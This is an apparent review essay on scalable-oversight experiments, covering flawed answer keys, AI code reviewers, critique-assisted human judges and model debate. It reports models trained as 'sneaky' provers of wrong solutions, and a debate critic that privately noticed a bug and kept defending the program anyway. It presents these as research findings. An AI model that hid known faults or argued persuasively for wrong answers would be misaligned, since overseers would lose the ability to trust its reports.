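In a hypothetical set of 200 programs, 100 are right and 100 are wrong. All the right programs pass the tests, and 80 of the wrong ones fail. An unaided judge and an assisted judge each review all 200.

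| Programs | Number | Rejected by the unaided judge | Rejected by the assisted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong and caught by the tests | 80 | 50 | 56 |
| Wrong but missed by the tests | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The unaided judge gets 90 + 50 + 4 = 144 programs right, or 72%. The assisted judge gets 90 + 56 + 16 = 162 right, or 81%.

The answer key lists the 20 missed programs as correct, so a judge gets credit for accepting them. The unaided judge accepts 16 of these and gets credit for 90 + 50 + 16 = 156 verdicts, or 78%. The assisted judge accepts only 4 and gets credit for 90 + 56 + 4 = 150, or 75%. The assisted judge therefore scores three points lower, although its true accuracy is nine points higher.

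The reversal happens because the assisted judge rejects six more of the caught programs and twelve more of the missed ones. Under the key, the six are scored as improvements and the twelve as mistakes. Measured balanced accuracy also falls, from 75.4% to 74.2%, so switching to balanced accuracy does not remove the reversal.

Shared errors can also make a gain look larger than it is. Suppose the model that wrote the tests also writes the critiques, and with those critiques the judge rejects 66 of the faulty programs that the tests caught but none of those they missed. Measured accuracy rises from 78% to 88%, while true accuracy rises only from 72% to 78%.

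Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they evaluate a new test against an older, imperfect one. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a new test detects 80% of cases and the reference test detects half. When the two tend to detect the same patients, the new test appears to detect 96%. Much of the distortion can cancel out when researchers compare two new tests. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the difference between two tests was strongly biased only if one test's errors closely matched the reference's and the other's did not. An oversight experiment creates this situation if an unaided judge misses the same bugs as the unit tests and a critic points them out.

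### A study of AI code reviewers

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) measured how well AI judges detect plausible-but-wrong patches, which pass a benchmark's original tests but fail stronger ones. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) each reviewed the same 90 patches to the web framework Django at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before answering. The models could see the problem report and the code, run commands and write their own tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the scoring tests.

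The labels came from the original SWE-bench Verified tests and the stronger tests of Yu and colleagues, some of which models had written using the developers' own fix. A patch counted as correct only if it passed both sets, which made 60 patches wrong and 30 correct.

After collecting the reviews, the researchers rechecked all 90 labels against seven written rules and changed eleven. They changed eight labels from wrong to correct. In seven of these cases, the failing test required a detail that the report did not specify, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message, and in the eighth the test was broken. They changed the other three labels from correct to wrong because each patch failed on an input that the developers' fix handled but no test used. The corrected key has 55 wrong and 35 correct patches.

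| Model and effort | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | 63.5% | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% | 73.5% | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | 74.4% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | 64.4% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 9% | 65.7% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | 71.2% | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | 58.1% | $0.002 |
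| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | 58.2% | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | 68.8% | $0.008 |

The researchers registered their hypotheses for Opus before its main reviews began. They expected fewer false acceptances at high effort than at low effort, and this was correct. At high effort, Opus rejected 13 wrong patches that it accepted at low effort, and accepted one that it rejected at low effort. They also expected medium effort to be at most 15 percentage points worse than high effort, and the difference was 1.8 points. Finally, they expected medium effort to cost at least 30% less than high effort, but it cost 20% less.

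The Sonnet and Haiku analyses were exploratory. Haiku clearly accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, while Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed the significance threshold. The researchers could not show that medium effort was nearly as good as high for either model.

Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, so none would reliably filter them out. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, 83% are correct before review, and 91% of the patches that Opus accepts at high effort are correct.

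At low effort, Opus accepted 33 of the 35 correct patches, 12 of them without using any private reasoning. It also accepted six wrong patches without private reasoning. Its low false rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that it checked carefully.

Correcting the labels changed which effort level scored best, but not which hypotheses held. With the original labels, Opus had its highest balanced accuracy at medium effort and Sonnet at low effort. With the corrected labels, both models scored highest at high effort.

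There is a larger doubt about the remaining wrong patches. After the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 assessed whether the problem report required the behaviour that each failing test checked. Its assessment was yes for 6 patches, no for 32 and unsure for 14; the other three had no failing test. After the researchers removed the 32 disputed patches, neither hypothesis about accuracy held for any of the three models.

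Much of that loss comes from the smaller sample. Without the disputed patches, high effort reduced Opus's false acceptances by 21.7 points, compared with 21.8 in the full set. But only 23 wrong patches remained, and the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 43.7 points to an increase of 1.0, so the evidence that high effort helps is weaker.

The reviewers' comments suggest that some disputed verdicts were reasonable. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made the patch wrong, but may have decided that the problem report did not require fixing it. Of the 27 reviews that rejected a correct patch, 18 pointed to a real defect that the developers' own fix also has. Language models sorted these comments, and no person checked the results.

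Opus had also memorised many of the fixes. Given only the problem reports, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not already appear in the reports. It accepted more of the wrong patches when it had memorised the whole fix, possibly because it compared the patch with the memorised fix instead of testing the code.

Shen develops Trust My Bot, a system for running AI agents, and Zhang is a member of it. The system's review step prompted the study. Wang declared no competing interests. The study found that no setting is a strong gate, which does not obviously favour the product. A Claude Opus 5.5 agent also wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper, which the researchers then reviewed.

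### Rechecking the labels

Rechecking only the answers on which the judge and the key disagree raises the judge's score even if the judge is guessing. Suppose a judge tosses a coin for each of 100 answers and agrees with the key on 50. Ten of the key's labels are wrong, five among the agreements and five among the disagreements. If an experimenter rechecks only the disagreements, five labels change in the judge's favour and the score rises to 55%. If the experimenter also rechecks the agreements, the five answers that the judge and the key both got wrong count against the judge, and the score returns to 50%.

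Shen and colleagues rechecked every label for this reason and set their rules before recalculating the scores. If there are too many answers to recheck, the experimenter can recheck random samples of both the agreements and the disagreements, then weight each sample's results by the size of the group it came from.

### Correcting the score

An audit of a random sample also provides estimates of a and b. The missed-error rate a is easy to confuse with the share of passing answers that are wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured both for programs written by a small Qwen model. The public tests missed about 12% of the wrong programs on the TACO benchmark and 9% on CodeContests. But 65% of the passing programs were wrong on TACO, compared with 21% on CodeContests, because the model solved far fewer of the TACO problems.

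If t is the share of answers that pass the checker, the estimated share that are truly right is

p = (t − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the worked example, 120 of the 200 programs pass, so the formula gives (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction when an AI judge supplies the labels, and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the audit. In one of the paper's examples, the AI judge correctly labels 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and keeping the interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 audited answers.

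Similar formulas correct a judge's own acceptance and rejection rates, but they assume that the judge's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested two such methods in simulations of medical tests. The better one was accurate when the errors were independent, but it could produce impossible values, such as rates above 100%, when a disease was very rare or very common. Both methods failed when the new test and the reference standard tended to err on the same patients.

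In the worked example with shared errors, the better method gives corrected accuracies of 80.5% for the unaided judge and 79.0% for the assisted judge. Even with the exact missed-error rate, the formula makes the assistance appear harmful.

Applying one correction to two groups can be just as misleading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, using an AI judge to label their answers. The first model was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A shared correction widened that deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing the first model's answers than the second's. A method that used a separate audited sample for each model correctly put the first model ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. An oversight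 experiment that uses answers from several models should therefore audit each model's answers separately.

When the checker and the judges may share errors, the experimenter should match each audited label to the judges' verdicts on the same answer. Suppose an auditor examines a random 60 of the 120 passing programs. On average, the sample contains ten incorrect programs that the checker missed, of which the unaided judge rejected two and the assisted judge eight. Doubling these counts gives 4 and 16 for all 120 programs, from which the experimenter recovers the true accuracies of 72% and 81%. This method doesn't assume that the checker's errors are independent of the judges', but it is imprecise. The nine-point gain has a margin of roughly six or seven points either way, because the estimate depends on which programs the auditor happens to draw.

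### Strict and lenient keys

Stronger tests can also fail programs unfairly, so a stricter answer key is not necessarily more accurate. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in which the original tests rewarded a program that failed the extra tests, and could confirm that the program was wrong in only 47.6% of them. The shares were 45.4% and 62.8% in two other model families.

If the experimenter can't settle the disputed answers, the remaining option is to report the results under both keys. The figures that Shen and colleagues give for Opus make it possible to compare three treatments of the 32 disputed patches:

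| Treatment of the disputed patches | Effort | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | Low | 67% | 6% | 57% | 64% |
| | High | 45% | 6% | 70% | 74% |
| Left out | Low | 57% | 6% | 74% | 69% |
| | High | 35% | 6% | 83% | 80% |
| Counted as correct | Low | 57% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| | High | 35% | 25% | 72% | 70% |

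High effort has the higher balanced accuracy in all three cases, but its plain accuracy is slightly lower than low effort's under the most lenient key. If the disputed patches are acceptable, part of the apparent benefit of high effort came from rejecting more good patches. That key is probably too lenient, since a patch can have a real fault that the problem report does not mention. People who know the project would have to examine the 32 patches to determine which key is more accurate.

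## What experiments with human judges found

Human judges cost far more than the AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues used, so most experiments with people are small, and many collect no verdicts. Some instead count the faults people find, and others test the programs they repair. The 2024 study of CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic, measured both fault-finding and verdicts, and critiques clearly helped only with fault-finding.

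### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues took programming questions and answers from the data OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into some of the answers and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They used a critic to check that the bugs were hard to find, and the researchers updated that critic twice. A second set of programs contained natural bugs that an earlier rater had explained.

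Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then wrote critiques of these programs, as did CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT. Other contractors compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who had written them. They saw a description of the known bug and rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included that bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs.

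Both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. The researchers think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, but also because some people didn't know particular Python libraries and some bugs were very hard to spot. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on programs with natural bugs. Part of that difference is probably because CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs and because natural bugs were easier for people to find.

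The critic models also reported far more nonexistent bugs than people did. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a directory called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path started with that text. CriticGPT correctly identified that another directory whose name began the same way would pass the check. It also flagged that the program could only read files, although the task had not asked for anything else. Critiques with more comments caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones.

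In the human-plus-critic teams, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. On natural bugs, raters preferred the teams' critiques 60% of the time over those of people working alone. The teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though more than the critiques people wrote alone.

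These results concern the quality of critiques. Every program in the two test sets had a known bug, so nobody could lose points for rejecting a correct program over an invented bug. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training labels, but they acknowledge that critics might introduce new biases instead.

### CriticGPT on competition programs

An appendix to the same paper describes an experiment in which a test suite determined the correct verdicts. The problems resembled those in CodeContests. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt each problem many times to obtain one program that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors from the same pool had 20 minutes to choose the passing program and could not run any code. Some saw a critique of each program.

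The data showed a small benefit from the critiques, but it was not statistically significant. People did have room to improve, since their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation. They had to sample many solutions to find problems on which people struggled to tell the programs apart, whereas the critic made only one attempt at each program and could not spot the bugs. They did not thoroughly test whether more attempts would help. They also used an early critic without the search procedure that later helped CriticGPT write more thorough critiques by sampling many continuations and keeping the best.

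The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people can use a good critique, because the critics rarely offered one. An experimenter could test that separately by giving judges a critique based on an input that makes the incorrect program fail.

A modest benefit also remains possible. If critiques raised accuracy from 65% to 70%, an experimenter would need about 1,400 independent verdicts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 20 minutes per verdict, the two groups together would require more than 900 hours of judging.

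Label errors may also have hidden some of the benefit. When the model rarely solves a problem, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong, and no critique can help a judge choose correctly between two wrong programs.

The experiments differed in much more than the answer key, so their results are not enough to conclude that critiques help people find inserted bugs but not bugs that tests reveal. The reviewers who wrote critiques could run code, took about fifty minutes, and worked on everyday programs with help from a better critic.

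### Programmers judging assertions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people who could read Python, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Each assertion in this experiment stated a condition that a function's output should satisfy, so participants were in effect judging a small checker.

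The researchers chose 26 simple functions and paired each with a correct and an incorrect assertion written by a language model. An assertion counted as incorrect if it raised an error for at least one correct output. Three researchers reviewed all the labels. Each participant saw ten assertions, each shown with its function and the function's description, and judged whether each assertion was correct.

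Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident about both kinds of assertion, at roughly 4 out of 5, and were no more confident when their judgements were right than when they were wrong.

Some of this gap reflects a general tendency to accept assertions. Participants accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones, or about 62% overall. Someone who accepted 62% of assertions at random would also have judged correct ones more accurately than incorrect ones. The 23-point difference between the two acceptance rates measures how well participants could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

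The largest gap came from a function that returns the distinct elements two lists have in common. The incorrect assertion did not remove duplicates from the first list. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion holds only if it returns two. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% accepted the correct one. If used as a test, this assertion would reject correct programs, and people who audit a test suite by reading it may overlook the same kind of fault.

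Most of the assertions each participant saw came with a comment explaining what the assertion checked. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others added a condition, left one out, or did both. The researchers had predicted that comments would help but found no significant benefit, even from exact comments.

Participants did worst with comments that left out a condition, judging 54.3% of the assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% without any comment. Yet their confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. Accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037), and confidence was significantly higher with incomplete comments than with none (p = 0.005). The paper reports no significant difference in accuracy between incomplete comments and none. It did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the evidence is stronger for increased confidence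 than for reduced accuracy.

Ten more programmers explained their thinking aloud while judging five assertions each. They usually read the description first and compared it with the assertion clause by clause. Before rejecting an assertion, they often worked through an input on which it failed, mostly to confirm an existing suspicion. Eleven of their 50 verdicts were wrong, and seven of those came from the 12 cases in which they relied at least partly on intuition.

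In the main experiment, participants took 123 seconds on average when they correctly rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. This is consistent with fault-finding taking effort, although people who already suspect a fault may also spend longer confirming it.

### Assisted code review

An incomplete critique can also draw attention away from faults it doesn't mention. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience. The developers wrote 72 reviews of six small projects, each available in Java and Python. They could run the programs and their tests. The researchers had inserted 48 faults, most of which made the code harder to maintain without causing wrong results.

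A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by ChatGPT, and a third from a complete review that listed every inserted fault. The researchers wrote the complete reviews but told participants that these were automatically generated.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted faults reported, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
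| Total time, mean | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence out of 5, mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the inserted faults on average. If reviewers had kept these and found half of the remaining faults themselves, they would have reported about 71%. Instead, they reported about as many faults as people working alone. They also concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had mentioned, and the extra issues in their reviews were mostly minor. The faults that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, which could explain some of the shortfall.

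The complete reviews greatly increased the number of faults reported, so the reviewers were willing to use good help. But these reviews contained no false claims, so copying everything would have scored as well as checking each comment. The differences in time and confidence were not significant, but 24 reviews per group are too few to rule out moderate effects.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after reviewers have submitted their own. Their results support this, although they did not test it. An oversight experiment could do the same and record each judge's verdict before and after the AI's assistance, which would also show how often the assistance changed a correct verdict into a wrong one.

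Workplaces usually have no answer key. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. Developers acted on many of the automated comments, though this does not prove that the comments were right. They also reported faulty and irrelevant comments, and the pull requests took longer on average to close.

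Judges' beliefs about who wrote the code may also affect their decisions. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four security faults. After each choice, the researchers told participants that one patch came from a person and the other from a language model, although models had written both. Most participants ignored this claim, but some switched to the patch they believed was human-made.

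Both patches in each pair passed the relevant tests, so the test results could not be used to determine which was better. The experiment shows that a label can change which patch a person prefers, which is a reason for oversight experimenters to hide the origin of answers from judges.

### Repairing programs and choosing outputs

The largest improvements came from an experiment in which people repaired programs. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 expert and 19 less experienced programmers, who worked for a total of 177 hours on 30 competition problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. The assistance was GPT-4's faulty program rewritten as smaller functions, each with a description of what it was meant to do. The rewritten program had to give the same outputs on the tests as the original, so that it didn't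 fix the bug.

To learn which divisions help, the researchers recorded how the share of tests passed rose as people worked. They scored each division by the area under that curve:

assistive value = ∫ (share of tests passed at time t) dt, from the start to the time limit T

A division scores highly if people repair the program quickly and completely. GPT-4 used examples of good and bad divisions, with programmers' comments on them, to criticise, revise and rank new divisions.

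| Repaired programs that passed every test | Original program | Divided program |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Less experienced programmers | 30.0% | 63.3% |

The less experienced programmers also reached a 68% pass rate on the tests in 12 minutes instead of 40. Most of the benefit came on hard problems. When people guessed which of two divisions would help more, they were right only 49.5% of the time, so asking judges what looks useful is a poor way to choose assistance.

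Everyone in this experiment worked on a program known to be wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the divided programs were easier to understand and fix, but not that dividing a program helps people decide whether it needs fixing. Some repairs may also have passed only because the tests were weak.

Another approach lets people judge a program without reading it. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) describes a system for database queries. A model proposes several candidate programs for a question such as "How old is the youngest person?" and estimates how likely each is to be right. The system then finds a small database on which the candidates give different answers, such as 19 and 23. A non-programmer reads the question and the database and picks the right answer, which counts against every candidate that gives a different one. This works only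 if the person can work out the answer for the small database and one of the candidates is correct.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to use debate with judges who had no programming experience. The judges decided which of two outputs a function would produce for a given input, after reading either a debate or a consultancy in which the model argued for the wrong output half the time. Running the function reliably shows which output is correct.

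The project ended after two pilots, the second with only five participants. The main difficulty was that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued poorly for wrong answers to easy questions. The researchers tried giving the model an altered record of the function's execution that supported the wrong output, but the same post reports that it still made obvious mistakes. A judge's rejection of such arguments does not show that debate works against a capable deceiver, and today's models might argue better.

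### Checking school mathematics

Training can also make a model's answers easier or harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

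In the main human experiment, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They saw roughly equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and were not told which of their verdicts were correct. The analysis uses 15,983 verdicts and excludes four people who did no better than chance. The judges became slower and less accurate as the model's training progressed, especially on problems the model could not solve reliably.

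The answer key may account for some of this decline. The researchers asked people to judge the whole solution, but the key covered only the final answer. Someone who rejected an incoherent solution that ended in the right number was therefore marked wrong.

The researchers then tried to make the solutions easier to check. In each round, they trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. They also trained the larger model by rewarding it for solutions that convinced the verifier. These solutions had to be right when the model played a helpful role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. The researchers then added them to the next verifier's training data.

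Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's. The trained model solved many more problems than the original, but fewer than the model trained only on final answers.

Judges also seemed to get worse at catching the sneaky solutions in later rounds. But this result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

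Presenting the same solution differently can change how people judge it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 students solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. Each student judged ten solutions and named the faulty step in any they rejected.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
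|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown step by step, with highlights | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of connected steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions contained an inserted error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. The verdicts alone therefore can't show whether a format improved understanding or made students more suspicious. Students' improved ability to locate the error is better evidence that understanding improved. However, the paper reports the same overall test statistic for verdicts, error location and time, which suggests a copying mistake. No two formats differed significantly in time.

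A format that helps people follow a solution can also make it more believable. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlighted the facts in the question that its reasoning relied on. People checked the answers nearly 25% faster and did better when the answer was right, but the highlights also made them more likely to believe wrong answers. If most answers in an experiment were right, this tendency to believe them would raise people's accuracy and could look like an improvement. That is unlikely in an experiment like that of Zhou and colleagues, where only one solution in ten was right.

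Researchers have done much less work on people checking formal proofs. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) analysed seven people who translated proofs into formal ones, one week with AI tools and another without. Experienced Lean users on the research team graded the results, with one grader per problem and criteria that the paper calls subjective. The participants were writing proofs, so the trial does not measure how well people judge them.

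### What separates the successes from the failures

The type of answer key does not explain the results by itself, since both inserted faults and test suites appear among the successes and the failures:

| Study and assistance | Task | Answer key | Share of items that were correct | Effect of assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues, critiques | Write a critique | Bug already found by a person | None | Team critiques preferred 60% of the time |
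| McAleese and colleagues, critiques | Choose the passing program | Test suite | Half | No significant gain |
| Kaufman and colleagues, comments | Judge an assertion | Researchers' review | Half | No significant gain |
| Tufano and colleagues, ChatGPT review | Report faults | Inserted faults | None | 50% found with or without it |
| Tufano and colleagues, complete review | Report faults | Inserted faults | None | From 50% to 100% found |
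| Wen and colleagues, divided programs | Repair a program | Test suite | None | From 30% to 63% repaired by the less experienced |
| Zhou and colleagues, new formats | Judge a solution | Inserted errors | One in ten | From 74% to between 81% and 86% correct |

The content of the help explains more of the results. Reviewers found all the inserted faults when the review they were given listed them all, but no more than usual when it listed fewer than half. The critics in the competition experiment mostly missed the bugs, and judges gained little. But even accurate comments did not improve verdicts on assertions. These comments restated what the assertion checked without saying whether that was the right thing to check.

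The share of correct items also matters. The clear gains come from experiments in which all or nearly all the items were faulty, so people who became more suspicious had few or no correct items to reject by mistake. In the two experiments where half the items were correct, critiques and comments did not significantly improve verdicts. This pattern is based on few studies, which also differ in time limits, tools and the quality of the help.

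An experimenter could separate these explanations by mixing programs that contain inserted bugs with their unedited originals, after checking that the originals are correct. Judges would accept or reject each program and name any bug they found. They would see either no critique, one written by a critic, or an accurate one written from the bug's description. Scoring the verdicts and the named bugs separately would show whether a critique that helps people find a bug also helps them recognise a correct program.

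## What experiments with model judges found

At 20 minutes per verdict, people would need about 325 hours to judge the 976 programs in Elasky and colleagues' code experiments. One full set of model debates about those programs, including the judge's verdicts, cost about $58. Differences like this lead many experimenters to use a weaker model in place of a human judge and a stronger one as the model under supervision.

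### What the substitution assumes

Model judges can stand in for human judges only if the gap between two models resembles the gap between a person and a model that knows more. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used model judges to save money and time. They say a key uncertainty is whether people could follow a superhuman system's arguments and judge them accurately.

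Models may also be unusually bad judges. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weighing a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly. A weak model often comes from the same developer as the strong one, as in all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, so the two may have learned the same misconceptions. A person's misconceptions would probably differ more from the strong model's.

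### Debate on code and logic

In Elasky and colleagues' debates, one model answers a problem and a copy of it acts as the critic. The critic opens by stating whether it agrees with the answer. Both then write two rounds of arguments, without seeing each other's argument for the current round, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In consultancy, the answering model defends its answer alone. In two shorter conditions, the judge sees either the answer alone or the answer and the critic's opening statement. The initial answers are the same across conditions wherever possible, and the CodeContests+ tests or the hidden ARC-AGI-2 grids determine which answers are correct.

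The gains below are in points of macro-F1.

| Answering model and critic | Judge | Task | Gain of debate over consultancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

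Debate clearly helped in three pairings. In the other two, the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points. In the first pairing, the judge accepted about 60% of the wrong programs after consultancy and about a third after debate, and it rejected correct programs about as often in both.

The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. Giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one made no significant difference in the first pairing and lowered the score by 5.6 points in the last.

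### The critic has to be better than the judge

Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. This was true in all five pairings, so it cannot explain why only three of them benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that the gains instead followed the difference between the critic's own verdicts and those of a judge who saw only the answer. Their counts give the following approximate rates:

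| Answering model and critic | Wrong answers rejected: judge alone | Critic | Right answers rejected: judge alone | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 36% | 73% | 6% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 78% | 17% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 60% | 49% | 35% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60% | 47% | 5% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 68% | 63% | 21% | 16% |

The Qwen3.5-122B critic caught twice as many wrong programs as its judge did alone. The Opus critic caught fewer wrong answers than its judge, but it rejected almost no right answers, while the judge alone rejected a third of them. The gpt-oss critic added little, since its judge caught more wrong programs without it.

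In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own. An experimenter could have got almost the same labels by using the critic's verdicts without the judge. The judge would matter more if the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment does not test that, because the prompts called the exchange collaborative and told the critic it would win by assessing the answer correctly.

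The researchers propose as a second condition that the judge must check the critic's claims, not just summarise them. They had Claude Opus read samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Among correct verdicts after debate, the three successful judges had checked in 91% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and Qwen3-4B had checked in 67% after consultancy and 53% after debate.

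Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the comparison cannot show whether each is necessary. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues therefore describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits five pairings. They recommend testing it on a small labelled sample before relying on debate for a new kind of task.

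### Two debates step by step

The paper illustrates the second condition with a success and a failure, but the transcripts in its appendix do not match its description of either.

The success concerns a program that had to build a tree with n vertices whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s, or print "No" if no such tree exists. A vertex's subtree is the vertex itself and everything below it. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which comes from attaching all the other vertices directly to the root, so that the root's subtree has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees have size 1. But the program rejected s as too small only when it was less than n.

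When the judge saw only the program, it traced the examples from the task and one easy case, then accepted the program. After the debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, for which the answer is "No" because the smallest possible sum is 5. It traced the program line by line, found that the program printed a tree with a sum of 5, and rejected it.

According to the paper, the critic supplied the bound of 2n − 1 and the judge verified it, but in the transcript the critic calls the program correct throughout. The bound appears only in the critic's working notes before its first speech. There the critic notices that the program fails for n = 2 and s = 2, but decides to keep defending it because it believes its instructions forbid changing sides. The judge rejected the critic's verdict too, citing the critic's faulty treatment of that case. The judge checked well, perhaps prompted by the critic's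 mistake, but the critic never openly raised the objection.

The judge overlooked a second bug. The program numbers new vertices one too high, so for n = 3 and s = 6 it makes vertex 3 its own parent.

The task in this failure is to find the smallest number of grid points to block so that no path of unit steps leads out of a circle of radius n. The gpt-oss program doubles a number m, starting from 1, until it is at least n, and prints 4m. For n = 0 it prints 4, but the correct answer is 1 because only the origin is inside the circle. According to the paper, the critic correctly objected that the program fails for n = 0, and the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that was not in the code.

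But the full program in the appendix does contain that special case and prints 1 when n is 0, so the critic's objection was false and the judge was right to dismiss it. The program is still wrong, since it prints 16 for n = 4 when the answer is 20. The critic was right to reject the program, though for a false reason, and the judge was wrong to accept it after dismissing that reason.

The measured gains do not depend on these two examples. The rates of checking are less certain because a model labeled the transcripts and, as the researchers acknowledge, no person has yet checked a sample of its labels.

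### Simpler prompts, stronger judges and shorter debates

The original instructions told the judge to distrust the answering model's defence, trace an example, demand a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, and accept it when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues noticed that the judge sometimes invented counterexamples to correct programs that both debaters had endorsed. They removed these instructions and judged the Qwen3.5-122B debates again, using both the original judge and Qwen3.5-122B itself.

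| Judge and prompt | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain of debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
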